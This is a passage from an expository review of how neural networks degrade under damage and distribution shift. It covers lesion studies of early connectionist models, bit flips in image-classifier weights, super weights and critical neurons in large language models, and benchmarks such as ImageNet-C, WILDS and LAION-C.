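Tolerance of damage is the easiest part of the connectionist claim to test. Psychologists call removing or altering parts of a trained network lesioning, by analogy with brain injury, and machine-learning researchers call it ablation. The results appear to conflict. Networks of the 1980s lost performance slowly as random damage increased, while some recent language models with billions of weights stop producing sensible text when an experimenter sets a single weight to zero.

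### A network that learned to read aloud

The best-known early experiment used NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Most output units stood for features of a sound, such as "voiced" or "nasal", and the experimenters took the sound whose features best matched the output. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, the network got 95% of the sounds right on those words and 78% on the next 439 words from the same child.

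Sejnowski and Rosenberg then added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight. The typical change was 0.25, almost a third of the weights' average size of 0.8, but it had little effect on performance. Larger changes lowered performance gradually. After changes of up to 1.2 per weight, the network relearned its task much faster than it had first learned it.

They concluded that "no single link or processing unit is essential", which is more than this experiment shows. It changed all the weights at once by moderate random amounts, and they report no test that deleted connections or units one at a time. Random changes mostly cancel in a large sum, so a network can tolerate them and still depend heavily on one connection. The conclusion also can't apply to the output units. The codes for the two "th" sounds in "thin" and "this" differ only in the "voiced" unit, so without that unit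 the network's output could not distinguish them. The conclusion is plausible for the hidden units, but testing it would require deleting them individually.

### Reading networks with lesions

Hinton and Sejnowski had done a similar experiment in 1986 on a smaller network, which linked 20 three-letter words to 30 features of meaning through 20 intermediate units. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, report that the intact network was almost perfect, and that removing single intermediate units made only 1.4% of its responses wrong. This is good evidence that no single intermediate unit mattered much. However, 59% of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of another word.

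Hinton and Shallice built a larger version in 1991 to model deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "river" as "ocean". Their network learned 40 short words using 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units, and 68 units for features of meaning such as "has legs" or "made of metal". A further 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and, over several steps, pushed a rough pattern towards the meaning of a known word. A stable state that draws in nearby patterns is called an attractor.

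The experimenters removed random sets of units or connections, or added noise to the weights, then presented all 40 words, repeating this ten times for each lesion. They counted an output as a response only if it was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's. Otherwise they recorded no answer. With one exception, every kind of lesion produced three types of error at rates above chance: errors of meaning ("cat" read as "dog"), errors of appearance ("cat" as "cot") and errors of both kinds ("cat" as "rat"). Patients with deep dyslexia make the same mixture of errors, and earlier theories had trouble explaining why these types occur together.

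The damage still caused many errors. Removing 30% of the connections between the letter units and the intermediate units left only 35% of the words correct. Removing all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 40% correct. In the second case, when the network gave no acceptable answer, its output was still nearest to the right category of word 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A good deal of information therefore survived, and "graceful" describes the kind of errors better than their number.

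Attractors help to explain the errors, but they also make some of them hard to detect. Damage shifts the borders between attractors, so a word may settle into a neighbour's meaning. The clean-up units make that wrong meaning as clear as the right one, so Hinton and Shallice's thresholds, which could reject a muddled output, would not reject it. Some patients have a similar difficulty. Researchers had studied the confidence of three patients, and one was as sure of his errors as of his correct answers.

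Damage could also have uneven effects that nobody could have predicted from the design. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections running from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of food words correctly but no more than 34% in any other category. A second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights, did not show this pattern after the same lesion.

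Dozens of similar studies followed. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys their methods, most of which remove a random share of units or connections, or add random noise. Because two random lesions of the same size can have different effects, experimenters repeat each one and report the mean. Averaging is reasonable for modelling patients, but it measures average-case robustness and may hide a rare, disastrous lesion. Experimenters also normally spare the bias weights, which set each unit's threshold and can matter a great deal.

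Guest and colleagues also tried to reproduce a 2007 result in which two kinds of damage had different effects on a network's knowledge. They succeeded with one set of training examples, where cutting connections harmed the naming of animals and artefacts alike, while adding noise to the weights harmed the naming of animals more. With a slightly older set of examples for the same model, cutting connections harmed the naming of artefacts more. The knowledge a damaged network loses therefore depends on both the damage and the statistics of its training examples.

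### What engineers asked for

Engineers who hoped to build networks into chips for aircraft and control systems set a stricter standard, that the output stay correct after any single fault. In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, Phatak and Koren (1995) proved that no feedforward network can guarantee this with less than threefold redundancy. The networks in their simulations usually needed much more, and they concluded that the conventional method of running three copies and taking a majority vote was best for most networks. They also found that networks without added redundancy tolerated most single faults fairly well.

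Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating single errors. He trained many small networks to sort patterns into six classes, ranging from the smallest network that could do the task to one about twice that size. An error in one connection had a very small effect, though not always zero, while an error in a neuron's output had a large effect. He called this surprising, given the general belief that networks are fault-tolerant.

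The difference arises because Piuri's neurons apply an S-shaped function to the sum of their inputs. If the sum is well above or below zero, the function is almost flat, and a small error in one input barely changes the output. An error in the output itself is not dampened this way before it reaches every neuron in the next layer. In networks with five layers instead of three, the error's effect grew as it passed through the extra layers. This agrees with the bounds of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, in which each layer may multiply an error.

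Piuri also retrained the damaged networks. Retraining almost removed the effect of a faulty connection, but often left a noticeable error when a whole neuron had failed. It helped least with a faulty output neuron, because there are no later weights to compensate. He concluded that networks are not fault-tolerant by nature and that designers should add protection where simulations show it is needed.

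His result conflicts less with NETtalk than it seems to, because he tested for fault tolerance, while Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested for graceful degradation. His networks were also close to the minimum size for their task and so had little spare capacity.

### Layers that a language model can lose

Today's networks are much larger, and in some respects they tolerate damage very well. Large language models, for example, are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most are transformers, stacks of layers that each add their result to a running total. "Skip connections" carry this total past each layer, so if one layer is missing, later layers still receive most of the information.

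Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most harm, and changes to the middle layers did the least. An ordinary program would rarely still work if a comparable share of its instructions were deleted or reordered, so this is one of the better modern results in support of the connectionist claim.

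This may be partly because other components compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and found that another layer then often did more of the same work. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in several families of models after removing single attention heads, the smaller parts that make up these layers. The repair was partial and varied a lot from one prompt to the next, so it is not a dependable backup. It also makes ablation results harder to interpret, since a component may look unimportant only because others took over when it was removed.

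### One bit in an image classifier

A network that tolerates missing parts may still fail when a part produces wildly wrong numbers. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested this on 19 image classifiers, from small digit readers to networks with more than 100 million weights. They flipped bits in the stored weights one at a time and measured accuracy after each flip. They tried every bit in the small networks, and the most important bit of each weight in samples of 20,000 weights from the large ones. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy.

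In nearly every network, between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable. Most also had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit reduced accuracy by over 90%.

The reason lies in how computers store numbers. The usual 32-bit format works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and 23 give the digits, called the mantissa. The number 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Computers store the exponent with 127 added, so −3 becomes 124, which is 01111100 in binary. Flipping different bits has very different effects:

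| Bit flipped | 0.15625 becomes |
|---|---|
| Largest bit of the mantissa | 0.21875 |
| Sign | −0.15625 |
| Second-smallest bit of the exponent | 0.625 |
| Largest bit of the exponent | about 5 × 10³⁷ |

The last flip changes the stored exponent from 124 to 252, which raises the true exponent from −3 to 125. Any ordinary weight smaller than 1 has a zero in this position, so the same flip multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. The other large exponent bits are usually ones already, and turning a one into a zero only shrinks the weight. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues counted flips in each direction, every harmful flip turned a zero into a one.

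A weight of 5 × 10³⁷ makes the next neuron's sum enormous, and the resulting signal overwhelms all others in later layers. Negative weights, roughly half of the total, usually do less harm. Most of these networks used rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative sum, so a huge negative weight usually silences just one neuron, which the network can tolerate. When the experimenters used a unit that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights in one digit-recognition network rose from 50% to 99%.

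Random bit flips can also cause these failures. In one network with 138 million weights, 42% of the weights were vulnerable to a flip of their largest exponent bit. Each weight has 32 bits, so a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of removing a tenth of the accuracy. About 52 random flips among the network's more than four billion bits would give even odds of at least one such loss. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network with 2.5 million weights lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of them. The two results are compatible only if the errors in the earlier experiment could not create such huge numbers. How gracefully a network degrades therefore depends on how much a fault can change a weight, which has little to do with whether the network's representations are distributed.

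Limiting the activations helped for the same reason. Hong and colleagues replaced the rectified linear unit with a version that never outputs more than 6. In a digit reader trained this way, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy. In AlexNet, an image classifier, making the replacement after training cut the share from 47% to 2.8%, but accuracy dropped from 57% to 40% because the limit cut off signals needed for classification. Setting each layer's limit to the largest value seen in normal use preserved accuracy and left 5.3% of the weights vulnerable. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent, eliminated the problem in the one small network they tried.

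A bit flip that destroys 90% of a network's accuracy is easy to notice if anyone checks the network on known images. Other flips could easily go unnoticed in a routine accuracy test. In three networks, the experimenters found single bits that, when flipped, changed the answer for one particular image to a particular wrong class, while overall accuracy fell by less than 5%.

### One weight in a language model

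Flipping an exponent bit introduces an extreme value into the network, while setting a weight to zero only removes that weight's contribution. Distributed representations should handle this kind of removal best, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a case where they handle it badly.

Their main metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. If the model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*t*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary.

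Llama-7B is a model with about seven billion weights. Yu and colleagues compared two kinds of damage to it:

| Damage | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 of the largest weights set to zero, sparing one | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Only the spared weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |

The damaged model wrote gibberish. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. It did less badly on multiple-choice tests, sometimes scoring a little above chance. Its perplexity of 1,211 was also well below the roughly 32,000 that guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give, so the model retained some information, though perhaps little more than which words are common.

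Yu and colleagues, who call the spared weight a "super weight", traced how it acts. It sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one. Skip connections carry this activation through all the later layers at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. The super weight's net effect is to hold down the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

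To test this explanation, they removed the weight but restored the enormous activation by hand at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%. This recovered about two fifths of the loss, so the activation explains much of the damage but not all of it.

Yu and colleagues mention earlier research that explained these activations as bias terms, constants the network adds whatever its input. If that is right, losing the super weight is like losing a setting the whole network relies on, rather than a particular stored fact. The psychologists who lesioned networks normally left the bias weights alone, so their experiments would have missed this kind of weakness even in a network that had it.

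### A handful of neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for critical neurons instead of critical weights in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed. They then silenced neurons in that order, one more at each step, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

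In many of the models this took fewer than ten neurons. In a model with 72 billion weights and, by their count, 1.1 billion neurons, it took three. A model with 70 billion weights also collapsed when a third critical neuron was silenced. With one silenced, it gave "Paris" a 74% probability as the answer to a question about the capital of France. With two silenced, the probability was 46%, and "Paris" was still the most likely answer. With three, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above "Paris".

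Qin and colleagues describe this as a sharp phase transition rather than a gradual decline. Part of the sharpness comes from the procedure, which stops at the first set of neurons that multiplies perplexity by ten, so the last step will always look important. But the rise was often far larger than the procedure requires. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, silencing five neurons raised perplexity from 11 to about 1.5 million. The claim that the neurons matter only as a group has weaker support, because silencing them cumulatively cannot by itself show whether the third neuron would have been enough alone.

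Gemma-7B reached a perplexity of about 6 × 10²¹ after losing three neurons, while guessing uniformly over its vocabulary would give about 256,000. A perplexity above the vocabulary size means that the model gives very low probabilities to the tokens that actually occur and high probabilities to others. A model with a perplexity of a million is also useless, so Gemma's far higher figure doesn't mean that it lost proportionally more ability.

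### Are some models sturdier?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the single-weight experiment on ten models. For five they used weights that Yu and colleagues had identified from spikes in the activations. For the other five they simply took the two largest weights in the layers where super weights usually occur. The results for seven of the ten show the contrast (ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four choices):

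| Model | Weights set to zero | How chosen | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | activation spikes | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | activation spikes | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | activation spikes | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | activation spikes | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | size alone | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
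| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | size alone | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | size alone | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They chose weights by size and may have missed the ones that matter, since Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of very large weights can be harmless. Qin and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B trained to follow instructions, and silencing four neurons in each raised perplexity to several hundred thousand or more. The two experiments probably gave different results for these models because the experimenters chose what to remove in different ways.

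The result for OLMo-7B depends heavily on the choice of measure. Its perplexity was close to that of uniform guessing, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. The test counts the model's most probable option as its answer, and, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, this ranking can survive even when every option has become extremely improbable. Someone who tested the damaged model only on multiple-choice questions would have seen a moderate decline and might have missed that it could hardly write. The experiment may also have been a milder test than it appears, because Yu and colleagues had listed four super weights for a version of OLMo-7B and the replication removed only two.

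Size does not seem to protect a model, and Qin's experiments show no obvious trend. One model with 32 billion weights withstood the loss of 27 top-ranked neurons before its perplexity rose tenfold, while a related model with 7 billion withstood only two. But the model with 72 billion failed after losing three.

Mixture-of-experts models, a newer design, divide parts of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su and colleagues (2025) found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B left it producing repetitive, uninformative text. Dividing a network into many parts that look interchangeable therefore does not make them equally important. An expert contains millions of weights, so removing three does far more damage than deleting one weight, and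 the result doesn't show that such models have super weights.

### Why random and chosen damage give opposite verdicts

Both sets of results are probably right, because they measure different things. If someone deletes 7,000 of Llama-7B's seven billion weights at random, the chance of hitting the super weight is about one in a million. Even deleting 1% of all the weights would miss it 99 times out of 100. Accuracy would fall by 35 points the one time it was hit, but the average drop over all the repeats would be only about a third of a point, too small to notice on a graph. Researchers running a 1980s-style experiment could therefore report graceful degradation in a network that deleting one weight can wreck.

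The gap is also much wider in language models than in the simple associative memory, where someone choosing which weights to delete had to remove about 7% of those feeding an output to cancel it. Every pattern in that memory contributed equally to every weight, so no connection could matter far more than the rest. Ordinary training doesn't impose this equality, and in language models it evidently produces a few weights that matter enormously and many that hardly matter.

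Research on compressing models shows the same unevenness. Bingham (2026), in *LegoLM*, replaced every weight in the main layers of Mistral-7B with the nearest of 128 shared values, and perplexity rose from 5 to about 57,000. When the 1% of weights that fitted the shared values worst kept their exact values, perplexity rose by only 0.03%. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had estimated from their damage experiment that 16 possible values per weight would be enough for NETtalk. When 99% of Mistral-7B's weights were limited to 16 values, its perplexity rose by less than 5%, so their estimate roughly holds for nearly all of its weights. Bingham also found that GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million weights, got only 23% worse when all its weights took one of 128 values, and concluded that the problem grows with scale. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the two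 models differ in much besides size.

The resilience to missing layers is also consistent with this. Super weights are mostly in early layers, which Lad and colleagues found were among the hardest to remove. Skip connections carry the enormous activation past a missing middle layer, but if the super weight itself is removed, every later layer loses that activation.

A tester who knows what to look for can find a super weight with little computation. Yu and colleagues needed only one prompt, because they could trace the spike in the activations to the weight that causes it. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 different texts through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. Someone who deleted Llama-7B's weights one at a time in random order would have to try about three and a half billion, on average, before reaching the super weight.

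## Accuracy on corrupted and newly collected data

Users are much more likely to give a network a blurred photograph, or a picture from a hospital or camera that supplied none of its training data, than to delete one of its weights. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. When experimenters can increase the shift in steps, they can plot accuracy against it, and the shape of the curve shows whether the model degrades gracefully. Most of this work uses image classifiers and photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images in 1,000 categories.

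### People and networks on the same distorted images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and three well-known networks classified the same distorted photographs. The twelve distortions included noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, most of them at seven or eight strengths. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle.

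Removing colour made little difference to people or networks. Under most other distortions, accuracy fell for both as the images got worse, but it fell faster for the networks. The gap was small for low contrast and larger for noise and blur. The networks also began to favour some categories, while people kept using all of them about equally. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle. Someone looking through a hundred of its answers would notice the problem, but could not detect it from one answer alone.

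Geirhos and his co-authors then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion, so the networks' design did not prevent them from handling it. But the skill hardly transferred to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion in the set except one of these two kinds of noise. They classified only 11–14% of images with the missing noise correctly, compared with 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

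This is hard to reconcile with graceful degradation. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person, yet when the noise changed from one to the other, a network lost nearly all the benefit of its training on noisy images. How large a shift looks to a person was therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost. The experimenters had only informal human comparisons for salt-and-pepper noise.

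### Corruption in graded steps

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) standardized this kind of test as ImageNet-C. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. Its rules discourage training on the same corruptions.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a measure of how gracefully a network degrades. For each corruption, they add up how far the network's error rate rises above its rate on clean images at each of the five severities, then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. They average this ratio over the 15 corruptions to get the final score. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. They concluded that robustness in itself had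 barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Their detailed results make it possible to work out average accuracies, which give a more mixed picture:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21% | 35 | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39% | 37 | 51% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0% | about 51% | about 28 | about 64% |

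ResNet-50 lost slightly more points than AlexNet, but it kept half of its accuracy while AlexNet kept little more than a third. The idea of graceful degradation is not precise enough to determine whether points lost or the share of accuracy kept is the right measure. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, did better on both. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute gains like this to greater capacity and redundancy, which is close to what the connectionists would have predicted.

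The averages combine very different results for different corruptions. ResNet-50 got 68% of images right when only the brightness changed, but 23% under impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise. It is unclear how much accuracy a perfect observer could have kept, because Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test people on these images and describe the worst of them as "pulverizing".

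A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next. When each photograph was gradually enlarged or reduced, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, although nobody had chosen the frames to fool it. A network's answer for a single image can therefore change under alterations that would hardly affect its average accuracy. The 15.6% isn't an error rate, because some of the switches were between two wrong answers.

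### Rebuilding the test set

Distorted images are artificial, and a fairer test might be new photographs of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, by following the original recipes as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels. Every model did worse on the new images:

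| Data | Model | Original test set | Rebuilt test set | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Most accurate network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | An early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Most accurate network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

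Recht and colleagues equated the drop in ImageNet accuracy with about five years of progress in the field. The newest models tended to lose the least, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images, because such tuning should have hurt the newest models most.

Their leading explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test it, they built other versions of the new ImageNet test set, varying the share of workers who had agreed that a picture showed its category. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set when agreement averaged 93%, and about 12 points lower when it averaged 73%. Every picture in both versions was correctly labeled, so a user of the dataset would probably never notice the choice that moved accuracy by 14 points.

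Oddly, none of the new sets was harder as measured by worker agreement, which was only 71% on the original images. But this measure is noisy because only about ten workers judged each picture. Some pictures scored well by luck, so the new images may have been harder than their scores suggested.

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, departs further from ImageNet. It shows household objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and its licence forbids training on it. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), accuracy on ObjectNet was about 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. Part of this drop may come from the design of the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the pictures contain several objects, while the tested models are designed for pictures of one. A model might therefore name a lamp behind the chair it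 was meant to identify, which is a different kind of mistake from failing to recognise a chair lying on its side.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue samples from a new hospital, wildlife camera photographs from new places, satellite images from later years, and online comments that mention different groups of people. The drop in accuracy varies widely. On the hospital data, where models judge whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, some models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals seen in training were just as accurate at the new one, while others fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

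### Accuracy on the line

That scatter is unusual. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For most shifts the points lay very close to a straight line. A line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet set, 99.0% for images with added fog, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

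The lines are straightest when each accuracy is converted into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model that would produce this. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

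Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the converted scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill on any such test set, so accuracies on two such sets are linearly related. Suppose σ is 1 on both and the new images are harder by 0.5. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the old images gets 90% on the new ones, and a classifier with 70% gets 57%. The better classifier loses fewer points, as the best networks did on the rebuilt test sets. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

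The straight lines support the graceful view in one important respect. Two models that do equally well on familiar data usually do about equally well on the shifted data, so an ordinary test is a good guide to which models will hold up. The hospital data are an exception, because an ordinary test there could not have distinguished the models that held up from the ones that collapsed.

But the lines compare many models under one shift, so they don't show how a single model's accuracy changes as the shift grows, which is what graceful degradation is about. Nor are the lines specific to networks. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods, which look up the most similar training examples, fall on the same lines as deep networks. Any gracefulness here therefore seems to come from learning from examples in general.

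The formula also suggests why curves of average accuracy look smooth. As μ rises, accuracy falls gradually along the normal curve, even if the classifier switches abruptly from right to wrong on every image, because the switch comes at a different point for each one. In the Jets and Sharks model, the answer for any one person stayed right and then changed. Averaged over the whole gang and many random errors, the model's accuracy would probably have fallen gradually too. A smooth average is therefore good news for someone who processes a million images, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to the next one.

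### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found that the relation was much looser for images with Gaussian noise and for the hospital data. In the hospital data, the scatter persisted after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Heavily distorting the training images reduced the scatter but did not remove it. On the wildlife photographs, a straight line explained 88% of the variation among models that had first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the rest.

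Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. They argue that others had missed such cases because researchers commonly keep only the models that score best on familiar data, and so may discard the most robust ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes one way this reversal can happen. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain irrelevant features, a model can use those features to memorise the wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy on new data.

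A more basic objection is that the usual test sets may miss important failures. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if a model relies on an accidental cue, only a shift that breaks the cue will expose it. They argue that a test set probably contains no such shift if models' accuracy on it has a strong positive linear correlation with their accuracy on the original data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of chest X-rays in which a collapsed lung could be identified from a tube inserted after diagnosis. Testing on X-rays from a new hospital would not reveal the problem if that hospital also took them after inserting the tube.

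Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, then looked for trouble inside the test sets that seemed well behaved. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted images for subsets on which better models did worse. The table gives the largest subset they found with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower):

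| Data | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue samples from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

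For the X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 over all the images but −0.60 over the subset of 55,000, so the positive trend must come entirely from the other 23% of images. A hospital that chose its model by overall accuracy could get one that does worse on most of its patients.

A search through so many subsets might find a reversed correlation by chance, so the experimenters measured the correlations on models that had played no part in the search. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker when those models also had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most commonly misclassified images showed almost no trend, so the search had not simply collected hard or mislabelled images. I put more weight on the existence of these subsets than on their interpretation. A correlation gives the direction of a relation but not its steepness, so the better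 models may be only slightly worse on these subsets. The X-ray subset also looks fairly ordinary, with one group of lung-lining conditions in 68% of cases, compared with 61% overall.

The same subsets did not produce a reversal in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Salaudeen's group warns against treating this as reassuring. Those models had not trained specifically on the "familiar" data, so both sets may have been equally new to them, or both may have been in their web training data.

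### Newer models against people

That last possibility affects most of the older tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that noise, blur and compression are common in web images, so a model trained on billions of them has already seen most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They easily found examples in LAION, a very large public collection of web images. Current models do well on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy barely falls as the corruptions become more severe, but this may only be because they trained on similar images.

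They therefore invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one cuts it into bent vertical lines, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. They tested 58 models and 19 people on the same 16-category task. The people had two and a half seconds per image, far longer than in the 2018 experiment.

Accuracy fell much more steeply than on ImageNet-C. The best models still matched the best people on the mosaic, vertical-line and "glitch" distortions, and clearly beat them on the other three. People did better on the strongest vertical lines. This largely reverses the 2018 result, although comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people slightly favours the models. The models also made different mistakes from people, and Li and colleagues suspect that they used cues such as stray background pixels. The experimenters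 set the distortion strengths so that accuracy would decline gradually from near perfect to chance, so the gradual curves are weaker evidence of graceful degradation than they appear.

Newer systems that can discuss images are still unexpectedly sensitive to some alterations. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images in two question-answering tests and tried them on models from four open families, Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma. How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lost. A mild frosted-glass effect lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on one test, often more than changes to colour or brightness that looked far worse. Stretching or resampling an image lowered it by up to 34 points. Geirhos and colleagues found the same mismatch with two kinds of noise, but with much larger losses.

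*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether such models can identify the distortion in an image. The best model scored 61.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, while people averaged 60.2%, or 65.7% by majority vote. The best model was therefore about as accurate as a typical person, but neither was reliable. Identifying a distortion also does not show that a model can tell when the distortion has made its answer wrong.

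### Familiar inputs or better generalisation?

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations for the progress since 2018. They took a large model that had trained on LAION, measured its accuracy on the new distortions, then trained it further on images with exactly those distortions and measured it again:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
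| Glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Average of the six | 57.2% | 87.7% |

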